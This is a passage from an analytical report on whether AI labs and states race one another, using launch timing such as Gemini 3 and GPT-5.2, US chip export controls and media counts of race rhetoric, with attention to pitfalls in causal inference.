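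A lab may also respond to rivals by delaying a release. Launching on the same day as a rival splits the attention of journalists and customers, and a lab may do better to hold back a model that looks weak beside the competition. AI Productivity's *Meta Delays Next Flagship AI Model* relayed reports that Meta had moved a model from March to May 2026 because it trailed the models of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in internal tests. If some labs hurry after a rival's launch and others wait, the two reactions can cancel out and make the timing of launches look random.

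None of the 15 gaps between releases in 2025 is between 8 and 16 days long, although almost four would be expected by chance. Labs might be launching either right after a rival's release or once the excitement has died down. A range chosen in advance would be empty by chance only about 1 per cent of the time, but nobody chose this one in advance, and almost any set of 15 numbers has some odd feature.

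Expected launches that don't happen are even harder to interpret. Many people expected DeepSeek to release its V4 model around 17 February 2026, but it did not. The newsletter AI Central suggested that the model might be late, or that DeepSeek might be watching its competitors. On 11 February, the day Zhipu launched GLM-5, DeepSeek had increased tenfold the amount of text its existing model could handle. If that was a response to Zhipu, it was too small to appear on any list of major releases.

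### Dates that regulators move

Legal requirements can also change a release date. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of them in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK, compared with the United States. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law. It attributes nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, limited language support or a product that wasn't ready.

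Comparing the same model across countries is a good way to isolate the effect of regulation, because the lab has the same training schedule and mostly the same main rivals everywhere. But the comparison misses delays that affect every market. A company that wants a single worldwide launch may hold back the American release until its European paperwork is done, and GovAI's data would then show no delay.

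A regional delay could mislead a study of racing. Anthropic released the Claude 3 models on 4 March 2024, but the web version of Claude 3 Opus didn't reach the EU until 14 May, the day after OpenAI launched GPT-4o. To a researcher using European dates, Opus would look like a reply to GPT-4o, even though Americans had been using Opus for ten weeks.

GovAI found no delays to public releases in the EU or UK in the first five months of 2026, but in June the American government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the model would go first to a small group of partners. The general release followed in July, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*. A researcher could defend using either the partner release or the general release as the release date, and the government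 influenced both.

### The missing dates

Release dates alone aren't enough to distinguish these causes, because each can put two launches close together. It would help to also know when a lab finished training the model and when it originally planned to launch.

| Why two launches are close together | When the labs finished training | Time from training to launch | Planned launch date |
|---|---|---|---|
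| One lab reacted to the other's launch | unrelated | shorter than usual | moved forward after the rival's launch |
| One lab expected the other's launch | unrelated | shorter than usual | moved forward before the rival's launch |
| Similar product cycles, new chips or a shared method | close together | as usual | unchanged |
| A regulator held one lab back | unrelated | longer than usual | moved back |

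Developers seldom publish either date. Some describe their training time only as "months", according to the notes to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. European law now requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, which can include the date a model went on the market. That would at least settle disputes about release dates. But the AI Accountability Lab found many gaps in the 39 summaries it assessed, and another 20 had not been published (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*).

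Without those dates, researchers could look for delays at one developer that its rivals did not cause. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some work after finding that its upcoming Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Days earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had insisted that it did not need to slow down. If Anthropic then took longer over its next model than it would have otherwise, that would suggest that pressure from OpenAI had been speeding it up. But the pause is only one event, and it would be partly a common shock if the danger found in OpenAI's model led other labs to check their own.

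Planned release dates occasionally leak. OpenAI reportedly changed the date of GPT-5.2 after Google released Gemini 3, so researchers can compare that model's actual release date with an earlier plan.

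## Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2: one launch as a natural experiment

In a natural experiment, an outside event, not the researcher, exposes some actors to a cause but not others. Google's launch of Gemini 3 is a promising candidate because journalists reported when OpenAI had planned to release its next model and what its managers did after the launch.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November | OpenAI releases GPT-5.1 |
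| 18 November | Google releases Gemini 3 |
| 24 November | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.5 |
| 1 December | Sam Altman sends OpenAI's staff a "code red" memo |
| Later that week | The Verge reports that OpenAI has moved GPT-5.2 forward from later in December to the 9th |
| 11 December | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 |

In the memo, Altman put more resources into improving ChatGPT and delayed other projects, according to *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025). He also told staff that a new reasoning model would come out the following week and had beaten Gemini 3 in internal tests. 9to5Mac reported the new date, citing Tom Warren of The Verge. If the original date was in December, OpenAI launched at most 20 days early, and perhaps only a day or two.

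Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told reporters on launch day not to see GPT-5.2 as a direct response to Gemini 3. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn 2025) reports her saying that the code red helped with the release but did not determine its date. OpenAI had worked on the model for many months, and outside customers had been testing it for several weeks. Kahn points out that the model therefore existed before the code red memo. But it may not have reached customers before Gemini 3 came out, since three weeks before GPT-5.2's launch was 20 November.

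Much of Simo's account is compatible with Warren's, but they conflict over whether Gemini 3 affected the release date. OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.2 in the 23 days after Google's launch, but it could have chosen 11 December over, say, the 18th because of Gemini 3. Warren relied on anonymous sources. Simo had a reason to deny any hurry, because OpenAI was facing lawsuits and criticism for rushing models to market, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). The new release date Warren reported was only two days off, which is some reason to trust his report of the original date.

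### What a valid rival shock requires

The change in release date measures the speed response only if Gemini 3 was unexpected, was not a result of OpenAI's own plans, and affected OpenAI only through rivalry. A control group would also require a comparable lab that Gemini 3 did not affect.

OpenAI surely expected Google to replace Gemini 2.5, which was nearly eight months old. The surprise was how good the new model was. Google attributed part of the improvement to pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Many people in the industry had thought pre-training would yield little further improvement.

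If OpenAI partly anticipated a strong Gemini 3, the change of date understates its response. Suppose that without competition from Google it would have released GPT-5.2 on 31 January. Rumours of a strong Gemini lead it to plan for 20 December, and after Gemini 3 launches it moves the release to 11 December. A researcher who knows only about the 20 December plan will measure a response of nine days, when the full response was 51.

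Google's launch was probably not a reaction to GPT-5.1, which had come out six days earlier. Google put Gemini 3 into Search and many other products on the first day, which must have taken more than six days to prepare. Over a longer period, Google was clearly reacting to OpenAI. It declared its own code red after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and later merged its two AI divisions (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025, *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race*). That history doesn't invalidate a study that covers only a few weeks, provided that OpenAI's plans for December did not influence Google's launch date.

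OpenAI may have been responding to information as well as competition when Gemini 3 launched, like the drug companies in Krieger's study. The launch was evidence that pre-training still worked, at a time when, according to rumours that Kahn and colleagues mention, many of OpenAI's large pre-training runs had produced no improvement. This evidence probably doesn't explain the date of GPT-5.2, which was almost finished, but it could explain faster work on later models.

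OpenAI had other reasons to act. Claude Opus 4.5 came out a week before the memo, and UnHerd reported that it and Gemini 3 had both outperformed GPT-5 in several areas. OpenAI had already declared a "code orange" over the quality of ChatGPT, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*, so some of the effort may have begun before Google's launch.

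The apparent fall in ChatGPT's traffic is doubtful as another reason, because there may have been no real decline. Kahn and colleagues cite estimates of 5.84 billion visits in November, down from about 6 billion in October, but November is a day shorter. Daily visits averaged about 194 million in October and 195 million in November. Gemini's daily visits grew by about 18 per cent over the same period.

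### When the control group reacts too

Researchers often account for other causes with difference-in-differences. They measure how much the exposed actor changed and subtract the change in a similar actor that was not exposed. If both would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the remainder is the effect of the shock. The calculation below compares OpenAI with Anthropic, which serves as the unexposed actor. The date of Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Headless Mode's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

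| | Earlier gap between releases | Next gap | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 to GPT-5.1: 97 days | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2: 29 days | −68 days |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5: 111 days | Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6: 73 days | −38 days |
| Difference | | | −30 days |

If Warren's report is right, OpenAI's original release date was at most 20 days after the actual one, so Gemini 3 cannot have brought the release forward by 30 days, the face-value estimate. OpenAI had planned a short gap anyway.

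A deeper problem is that Anthropic also competes with Google. If Gemini 3 led both labs to launch 14 days early, subtracting one change from the other would give an effect of zero. If it led OpenAI to launch 14 days early but Anthropic to hold its model back for 10 days to avoid competing for attention, the estimate would be 24 days instead of 14. Statisticians call it interference when an event intended to affect one subject also affects the subjects used for comparison. Anthropic may also have been reacting to OpenAI's reaction. Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day as OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

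A synthetic control has the same weakness. It compares OpenAI with a weighted average of several labs, with the weights chosen so that the average matches OpenAI's pace before the shock. Suppose the weights are 60 per cent for Anthropic, 30 per cent for xAI and 10 per cent for Meta, and Gemini 3 leads them to launch 10, 6 and 0 days early, for an average of 7.8 days. If it leads OpenAI to launch 14 days early, the estimated effect is only 6.2 days. Careful matching can make this worse, since the labs most like OpenAI get the most weight and probably have the most reason to react to Google.

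There are also too few labs for a convincing test. The usual check is to repeat the calculation for each comparison lab and rank the results, as with the placebo dates for Zhipu's shares. With four comparison labs, the p-value can't be lower than one in five.

A researcher could instead compare ChatGPT, which competes directly with Gemini, with an OpenAI project that doesn't. But OpenAI moved people from other projects to ChatGPT. If ChatGPT's next update came two weeks sooner and the other project finished two weeks later, the comparison would show a four-week effect, twice the actual speedup.

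Comparing GPT-5.2's release date with the date OpenAI had planned avoids these problems because it needs no second lab. But it requires knowing how closely OpenAI usually keeps to its planned dates. If its launches typically slip by a week, even a launch on the original date would have been a sign of hurry.

### An earlier launch, faster development or shorter tests

The evidence on GPT-5.2 mostly fits OpenAI launching a finished model early rather than speeding up its research, since customers were already testing the model and in his memo Altman promised it within days. The 29-day gap after GPT-5.1 is not strong evidence of faster development either, because GPT-4.5 had followed o3-mini by 27 days in early 2025.

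Faster development would more likely have affected OpenAI's later models. Kahn and colleagues reported that the code red was to last eight weeks and end in late January with a second large product update. To tell whether that update came sooner because of Gemini 3, a researcher would need to know when OpenAI, before 18 November, had expected to release it.

Shorter safety tests would be evidence for the safety response. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on launch day, reports many tests of GPT-5.2, including outside evaluations by the security company Irregular and by Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behavior, but it does not give the length of any testing period. One version of the model, GPT-5.2 Instant, was worse than its predecessor at resisting jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals). OpenAI blamed some of this on grading errors and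 promised to investigate the rest for future updates. With more time, OpenAI might have fixed the problem, but a lab in no hurry might also have considered it acceptable.

In April 2026, more than four months after launch, OpenAI added tests of whether the model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing. GPT-5.2 Thinking did somewhat worse on average than GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI seems to have skipped these tests in December, but the added section also uses a method from a 2026 paper, so the tests may not have been ready at launch.

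Some employees reportedly asked to delay the launch to improve the model (Bellan, 2025, *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after 'code red' memo*). This is the trade-off between time and quality in Hill and Stein's model of scientific races, though the request may have had nothing to do with safety. Simo denied that OpenAI had rushed the release and said GPT-5.2 was safer than earlier models. OpenAI also did not hurry every release. It postponed ChatGPT's "adult mode" from December to early 2026 while it worked on telling teenagers from adults.

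### Did total effort rise?

The code red seems to have shifted effort between projects more than it increased the total. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) describes Altman as "redirecting internal resources" towards ChatGPT. Gizmodo reported temporary team transfers and delays to advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse. Staff may also have worked longer hours, but Goldman only guesses that some would cancel their winter plans.

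Moving effort between projects can still be a speed response. In Gan's model, taking resources from advertising to build better models would count as racing. But according to UnHerd, the memo's priorities included ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation, which matter for keeping customers and have little to do with being first to build much more capable AI.

Reassigning engineers reduces safety testing if they come from testing, but not if they come from advertising. None of the delayed projects in these reports was a safety project, although journalists would be less likely to hear about one. The delay to advertising is still better evidence of competitive pressure than a public statement would be, because OpenAI was giving up revenue it had counted on.

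### Two thinner cases

Altman had promised a response to a rival before. A week after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, he called it impressive and promised "much better models," according to Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025). In the post, which TechRadar's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek 'impressive'* reproduces, he also wrote "we will pull up some releases." But he said that OpenAI would mostly continue with its research roadmap, as TweakTown's *OpenAI CEO calls DeepSeek R1 'impressive'* noted.

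OpenAI released o3-mini four days after the post. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* had guessed that Altman was referring to o3, which OpenAI had already unveiled and would presumably have released soon anyway. Altman named neither a model nor an original date, so almost any later launch could count as keeping the promise. OpenAI advertised a response in January, when it needed to show that it could keep up, and denied one in December, when it was under criticism for moving too fast, so both statements were convenient.

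Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, eight days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Opus 5 overtook Kimi K3 on a leading index of benchmarks. This sequence is behind the suspicion that American labs hold models in reserve, but Taboga found no public evidence that they do.

There is some evidence that Opus 5 was coming anyway. On 8 July an unannounced Anthropic model called Honeycomb appeared briefly in the coding tool Cursor. Valletta Software's *Claude Opus 5 Next Week?* (2026), last updated the day before K3 came out, collected rumours that Honeycomb was Opus 5 and would launch by the end of the month. The rumours were unconfirmed and Valletta is a software vendor, but the rumours can't have been a reaction to K3.

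Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives May 2026 as Opus 5's knowledge cutoff, so Anthropic can't have finished the model before May. It still had to complete the training and run safety tests, some of them with the UK AI Security Institute. That left little time to hold back a finished model, though Anthropic could still have brought the launch forward by a few days.

Anthropic was also releasing models so often, on 28 May, 9 June, 30 June and 24 July, that a launch soon after K3 was likely in any case. On a day picked at random from that period, there was a 42 per cent chance that its next release would come within eight days.

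Anthropic may also have been responding to launches other than K3. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 on 9 July (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5*). Android Authority's *Anthropic's new Claude model comes close to Fable 5* (2026) presented Opus 5 as a reply to Google, which had just announced Gemini 3.6. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* does not mention K3, and Anthropic kept the price the same as for the previous Opus model.

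These cases are also a biased sample, because they attracted attention when one launch followed another. OpenAI had declared earlier code reds over DeepSeek and Claude, but it has presumably ignored many other launches. A fairer study would list every major rival launch without looking at what came next, then find the release date OpenAI was planning just before each one. Leaks are a poor source for those dates, since journalists are more likely to report a launch that a company has moved than one that is still on schedule.

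## US chip export controls as a test of race behaviour between states

Researchers have modelled races between states for about a century. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and a Quaker, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives his equations for an arms race between countries A and B:

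change in A's arms = *k* × (B's arms) − *a* × (A's arms) + *g*

change in B's arms = *l* × (A's arms) − *b* × (B's arms) + *h*

*k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other, so they are a state-level version of the speed response. *a* and *b* are "fatigue", or how much existing arms slow further spending, and *g* and *h* are standing grievances. The race stabilises if *ab* is larger than *kl*, but both arsenals can grow exponentially if it is smaller.

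### Why spending figures rarely reveal a reaction

Richardson tested the model on the military spending of the two alliances that fought the First World War. Their spending grew exponentially from 1908 to 1914, which he took as support for the model. But Smith points out that arms industries and their domestic supporters, or a shared fear of a third country, could produce the same growth in each country.

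Suppose A and B each have 100 units of arms and no grievances. If the reaction coefficients *k* and *l* are 0.15 and the fatigue coefficients *a* and *b* are 0.05, each country adds 15 − 5 = 10 units in a year. If neither country reacts to the other, but domestic lobbies push arms up by 10 per cent a year, each also adds 10. The figures match in every later year too, because data on two equal rivals can identify only the difference between reaction and fatigue. The same ambiguity affects AI research. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) documents rapid growth in both countries up to 2023, but each could have grown this fast without reacting to the other.

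Longer series have not helped much. *Arms Race Modeling* examined twelve pairs of countries commonly described as being in an arms race, and found that in most pairs each country's spending was independent of the other's. Military spending by India and Pakistan did fit a stable action-reaction pattern from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Smith, Dunne and Nikolaidou (2000), in *The econometrics of arms races*, discuss this kind of instability and the problem that countries act on what they expect their rivals to do. A researcher must also choose a measure (dollars, share of national income or warheads), an exchange rate and a time lag. Smith warns that researchers can keep trying different versions until one confirms what they already believed.

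A shock to one country is more informative. The table shows how many units each country adds in the next year if an accident destroys 20 of B's 100 units.

| | Countries react | Domestic growth only |
|---|---|---|
| Each country, without the accident | 10 | 10 |
| A, after the accident | 7 | 10 |
| B, after the accident | 11 | 8 |

### The controls as a shock to China

American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China look like a shock of this kind. AI developers need large numbers of these chips, and the best ones come from American companies, above all Nvidia.

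| Date | What the United States did | Why the date is hard to use |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted advanced chips and the equipment for making them | It had already restricted some Nvidia chips in August |
| October and November 2023 | Closed loopholes and covered more equipment | Chinese developers had bought chips designed to comply with the first rule |
| April to July 2025 | Required licences for Nvidia's H20, a chip made for China, then said it would grant them | The policy reversed within about three months |
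| 19 November 2026 | Required licences for chips in foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies | Existing suppliers have 90 days to get a licence |

In Richardson's model, the handicapped country tries harder and the leader relaxes. Some AI race models likewise predict that a leader takes more care as its lead grows, but the models disagree about those who are behind. China might therefore respond to the controls by trying harder, taking less care or giving up, and each response would fit at least one model.

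Chip controls also differ from the accident in the table because they make every further step more expensive, which is closer to an increase in B's fatigue. If *b* rises from 0.05 to 0.08, B adds 7 units a year instead of 10, although it reacts to A as strongly as before. Slower Chinese progress would therefore not show that China had stopped racing, so a test has to measure effort separately from results.

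### What American suppliers lost

The United States also restricts sales to individual companies by putting them on official lists, the best known being the Entity List. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, used these listings rather than the October 2022 rule, examining 250 cases from 2010 to 2022 in which the government listed a Chinese customer of an American company.

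By 20 days after the announcement, the suppliers' shares had fallen by 2.5 per cent more than general market movements explain. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and all 156 together lost about $130 billion. Their shares had shown no clear abnormal fall in the ten days before the announcement, so investors do not seem to have expected the listings. The suppliers' revenue then fell by 8.6 per cent and their employment by 6.6 per cent, relative to similar companies that also exported to China.

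The revenue result is more convincing than the share-price result because its comparison group, the other exporters, faced the same trade war, while the share-price calculation has no comparison group. The United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods less than a week before it added the telecoms company Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019, which may explain part of the fall in Huawei's suppliers' shares. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk* also found that the suppliers' share prices later recovered, so the loss was partly temporary.

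This evidence shows that holding back a rival was expensive for American industry. It doesn't measure payoff rivalry, because the suppliers were selling to the Chinese companies rather than competing with them. A report cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) put Nvidia's lost sales from the H20 restrictions at $8 billion in a single quarter. Keeping a policy despite such costs is better evidence of a government's priorities than a speech, although the priority could be military security rather than winning a race in AI.

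Little evidence suggests that a longer lead made American chip companies invest or innovate less. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant fall in the suppliers' capital investment. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* compared affected and unaffected companies among 30 chip firms, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* summarises the result as no harm to innovation. However, these studies cover chip companies, while the race models are about AI developers.

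### Chinese purchases and investment

Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, studied rules that apply to all Chinese buyers, including the rules of October 2022 and November 2023. They used monthly data on exports of 32 kinds of product from January 2017 to August 2024, and compared restricted products going to China with products and destinations that the rules did not affect. American chip exports to China fell by 21 per cent. Other countries' exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose by 66 per cent, or about $11 billion a year, and the European Union's rose by 139 per cent.

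KIEP's *Investigating the Effect of the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on China* instead reports a 32.5 per cent fall in Chinese imports of this equipment after October 2022. Both results could be right, because the increase in Bonnet and colleagues' data became clear only after about eight months, and they measure it against other trade rather than against the previous level.

The increase in Chinese purchases of chipmaking equipment looks like an effort to catch up, but some of it may be stockpiling. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own restrictions on equipment during 2023, at American urging. A Chinese chipmaker that expected to lose its Dutch supplier would have bought early even if it had no interest in overtaking anyone.

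Public investment is no easier to interpret. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* reports that China announced a $47.5 billion chip fund in May 2024. This was the third round of state investment in a decade, and the first two, in 2014 and 2019, came before the October 2022 rule. The third round looks like a response to the controls, but to measure that response, a researcher would need to know how large the round would have been without them.

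### Research that rises and falls

The strongest evidence of extra effort comes from an older US rule restricting exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. The 2006 draft covered 77 product categories, but officials dropped 18 before the rule took effect in 2007. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese companies that had imported the restricted products with companies that had imported only the dropped ones.

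| Study | Restriction | What it measured in Chinese companies | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2007 product rule | Research spending | +49% |
| Liu and colleagues | 2007 product rule | Patent applications | +41% |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List | Patent applications | −10% |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List | Patent applications, adjusted for quality | −14% |
| Albertson and colleagues | Entity List | Revenue | −58% |

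The dropped products make an unusually good comparison group, but officials did not choose them at random. They considered each product's military importance, how much of it the United States exported and whether China could buy it elsewhere. Companies that relied on the restricted products may therefore have been in more advanced industries, where research was growing faster anyway. Liu and colleagues still found the increase after matching companies on their earlier characteristics, which makes this explanation less likely.

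*Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) found, by contrast, that patenting fell at companies on the Entity List compared with unlisted companies that had similar patent records. The fall came entirely from companies that had previously worked with American inventors, while patenting rose at the other listed companies. So the listed companies probably didn't stop trying to innovate. Losing access to a component gives a company a reason to invent a substitute, but losing its American colleagues makes it less able to invent anything.

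The drop in revenue can mislead researchers because it can raise a company's research intensity, usually measured as research spending as a share of revenue, even when the company is trying no harder than before. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) mentions several studies in which listed companies increased their research intensity. If a company spends 10 on research and earns 100, its intensity is 10 per cent. If its revenue then falls by 58 per cent and its research spending stays the same, its intensity rises to 24 per cent.

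### Efficient models and late ones

Chinese AI developers have done a lot with limited hardware. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the October 2022 rule. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) reports that Tencent used H20s for its Hunyuan-Large model, and argues that efficiency gains have eroded the American advantage. But developers everywhere were learning to use chips more efficiently, so showing that the controls caused the Chinese gains would require a comparison with American developers over the same years.

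*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compares China and the United States. Around major American policy events, the rate at which developers copied open-source language-model projects to work on them rose by 0.143 copies per project per week for Chinese projects and 0.012 for American ones. After 2022, Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that need less computing power. The paper describes these patterns as "consistent with" a response to the controls. That caution seems right, because ChatGPT came out less than eight weeks after the October 2022 rule and OpenAI did not offer it in China, which gave Chinese developers a separate reason to turn to open models.

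The most direct evidence on timing is a forecast by Moonshot, which usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The November rule may not cut off all access. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule applies only above a threshold of computing power equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and that data centres can apply for licences. The forecast may also be meant to give Moonshot an excuse if its next model is late.

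Even if the forecast is accurate, it measures how much the controls handicap a company, not how the company reacts to a rival. A company with half the chips will take longer whether or not it is racing. The response of American developers would be more revealing, because they should slow down if fear of Moonshot has been hurrying them. But the rule also affects them directly. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, and that the price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell by 7 per cent in November. Cheaper computing could offset any slowdown caused by weaker competition.

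Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but did not. The delay could have two causes, the remote-access rule and new safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. One source partly blamed the safeguards. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which found that Chinese organisations were using distillation to offset the chip controls. The safeguards and the rule therefore affected the same companies at around the same time. Zhipu also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, so a count of releases would show no delay.

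### Policy that follows the race

A shock to a rival is a valid test of racing only if the race did not cause it. The US chip controls do not meet this condition. CEPA reports that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said their aim was to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". The remote-access rule also followed a Chinese success. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and by early August an American agency was examining how Chinese companies rent chips abroad, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

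If American officials tighten chip controls in response to rapid Chinese progress, the controls can appear to speed up progress when they slow it. Suppose Chinese developers advance by 10 points in a normal year and 16 in a strong one, and strong years come in pairs. Officials tighten the controls after the first strong year, which cuts progress in the second from 16 points to 14. A researcher who compares that 14 with the normal 10 will conclude that the controls increased progress by 4 points, when they reduced it by 2.

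Anticipation distorts the timing of a control's apparent effect. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* reported on the November rule while officials were still drafting it. Suppose a company uses 100 chips a quarter, hears that a ban is coming and buys 200 in the last quarter before it. Its purchases then fall from 200 to zero, a drop of twice its normal use, but its work continues unchanged for another three months. Something like this did happen: according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), Chinese laboratories including DeepSeek have reported using Nvidia A100 chips they acquired before the controls.

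Evasion and legal workarounds make the shock smaller than the text of the rules implies. Gupta and colleagues describe Chinese developers using restricted chips as well as permitted ones, and renting chips abroad was legal until the United States restricted it. An apparent lack of effect could therefore mean that Chinese developers adapted well, or that they lost fewer chips than the United States intended.

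### General AI or industrial substitution?

Even if Chinese companies did respond to the controls with more research, the 2007 rule suggests that this would be weak evidence of a race to general AI. The rule serves roughly as a placebo date, because nobody was racing to build general AI in 2007, and research spending by the affected companies still rose by half. The increase was concentrated in companies that the state did not own, as one would expect if they were protecting their businesses rather than carrying out a national plan.

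Much of China's response since 2022 fits the same explanation. The controls leave out the older types of chip used in cars and household electronics, and China was already subsidising chip production before they began. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes a more urgent push for self-sufficiency that covers equipment, materials and chip design as well as AI processors. Distrust of its supplier would be enough to make a country want all of these.

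Releasing open-weight models is also an odd choice for a Chinese developer that believes the first to reach general AI will take everything, because competitors can use its work. A developer that is behind might still release them to cut into the leader's profits. Jin and colleagues find that Chinese policy documents link openness to wider adoption, common standards and technological self-reliance. Self-reliance was already a priority in the five-year plan that began in 2016.

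Chips are useful both for racing towards general AI and for ordinary business, so spending on them cannot show which a developer is pursuing. It would help to know how Chinese developers allocate their advanced chips when supplies tighten. A developer racing towards general AI would protect its largest training runs and let paying customers wait, while an ordinary business would be more inclined to serve its customers first. Outsiders can see very little of this. The database behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers only 10 to 20 per cent of China's AI computing power, and the paper suggests that the controls may have given Chinese owners a reason to be more secretive.

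## What the words of governments and companies can show

Governments and AI developers seldom reveal how they use their chips, but they often talk about who is ahead. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out an American pause, arguing that "the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Researchers have searched millions of articles and many policy documents for statements like this. Their counts show how people describe competition in AI, but it is much harder to tell from them whether the speakers are racing.

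### Turning text into data

To measure race talk, a researcher has to choose a collection of texts (a corpus), define what counts as race talk, and get people or software to mark the texts that contain it. A second coder then marks some of the same texts to check whether different readers understand the definition the same way.

*Mainframes* (2020), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected more than 4,000 English-language articles about AI that Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs published between 2012 and 2019. Its "competition frame" covers any description of AI development as a race between two or more actors, whether countries or companies, so it includes "battle for talent" as well as "arms race" and "Sputnik moment". The researchers also recorded whether writers used the frame to explain the world, to argue for a change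 or to criticise the frame itself. Most uses were explanations. The number of articles with the frame grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015.

That peak rests on few articles, since coders found the frame in only 293 over eight years. *RheFrameDetect* (Ghosh and Loustaunau, 2021), which describes software trained on CSET's data, reports that the frame appeared in 249 of 3,496 Reuters articles on AI, 43 of 537 from Defense One and one of 55 from Foreign Affairs.

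Two coders independently read a tenth of the articles and agreed on 97 per cent of them. But only about 6.7 per cent of the articles contained the frame, so coders who each marked that share at random would still have agreed 88 per cent of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the two coders scored about 0.76, which is respectable.

The follow-up, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), used a keyword search instead of readers. It searched 7.9 million articles from 2012 to 2020 and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. An article counted as competitive if "AI" or "artificial intelligence" appeared within 20 characters of a term such as "arms race", "battle", "rivalry" or "strategic advantage". The study compared the competitive frame with three others.

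| Frame | Occurrences, 2012–2020 | Occurrences in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
| World without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

The competition frame's share of AI articles was about the same in 2020 as over the whole nine years. More than 40 per cent of the competition articles date from 2020 because the press was publishing far more about AI by then.

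The search also missed many articles. Imbrie and colleagues read 250 articles to check what it had missed, and found "only six" that should have counted under one of the four frames. If the same rate holds for the 122,000 or so articles without a detected frame, the search missed about 2,900, nearly as many as the 3,207 it found. Because the sample was small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 1,100 to 6,300.

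Many of the competition articles came from companies. PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, which distribute press releases, supplied 30 per cent of them. A count of these articles therefore gives a start-up's advertisement of its lead in the "AI battle" the same weight as a general's warning of an arms race.

### How the phrase list changes the count

Ghosh and Loustaunau print ten short passages to illustrate the coding. CSET's readers counted eight as competitive, including one that described Amazon as "so far ahead of everybody else" and one in which a firm boasted that it was "growing its leadership" in AI. They rejected the other two, one of which mentions the trade war between the United States and China. The table shows what different search rules would find in these passages.

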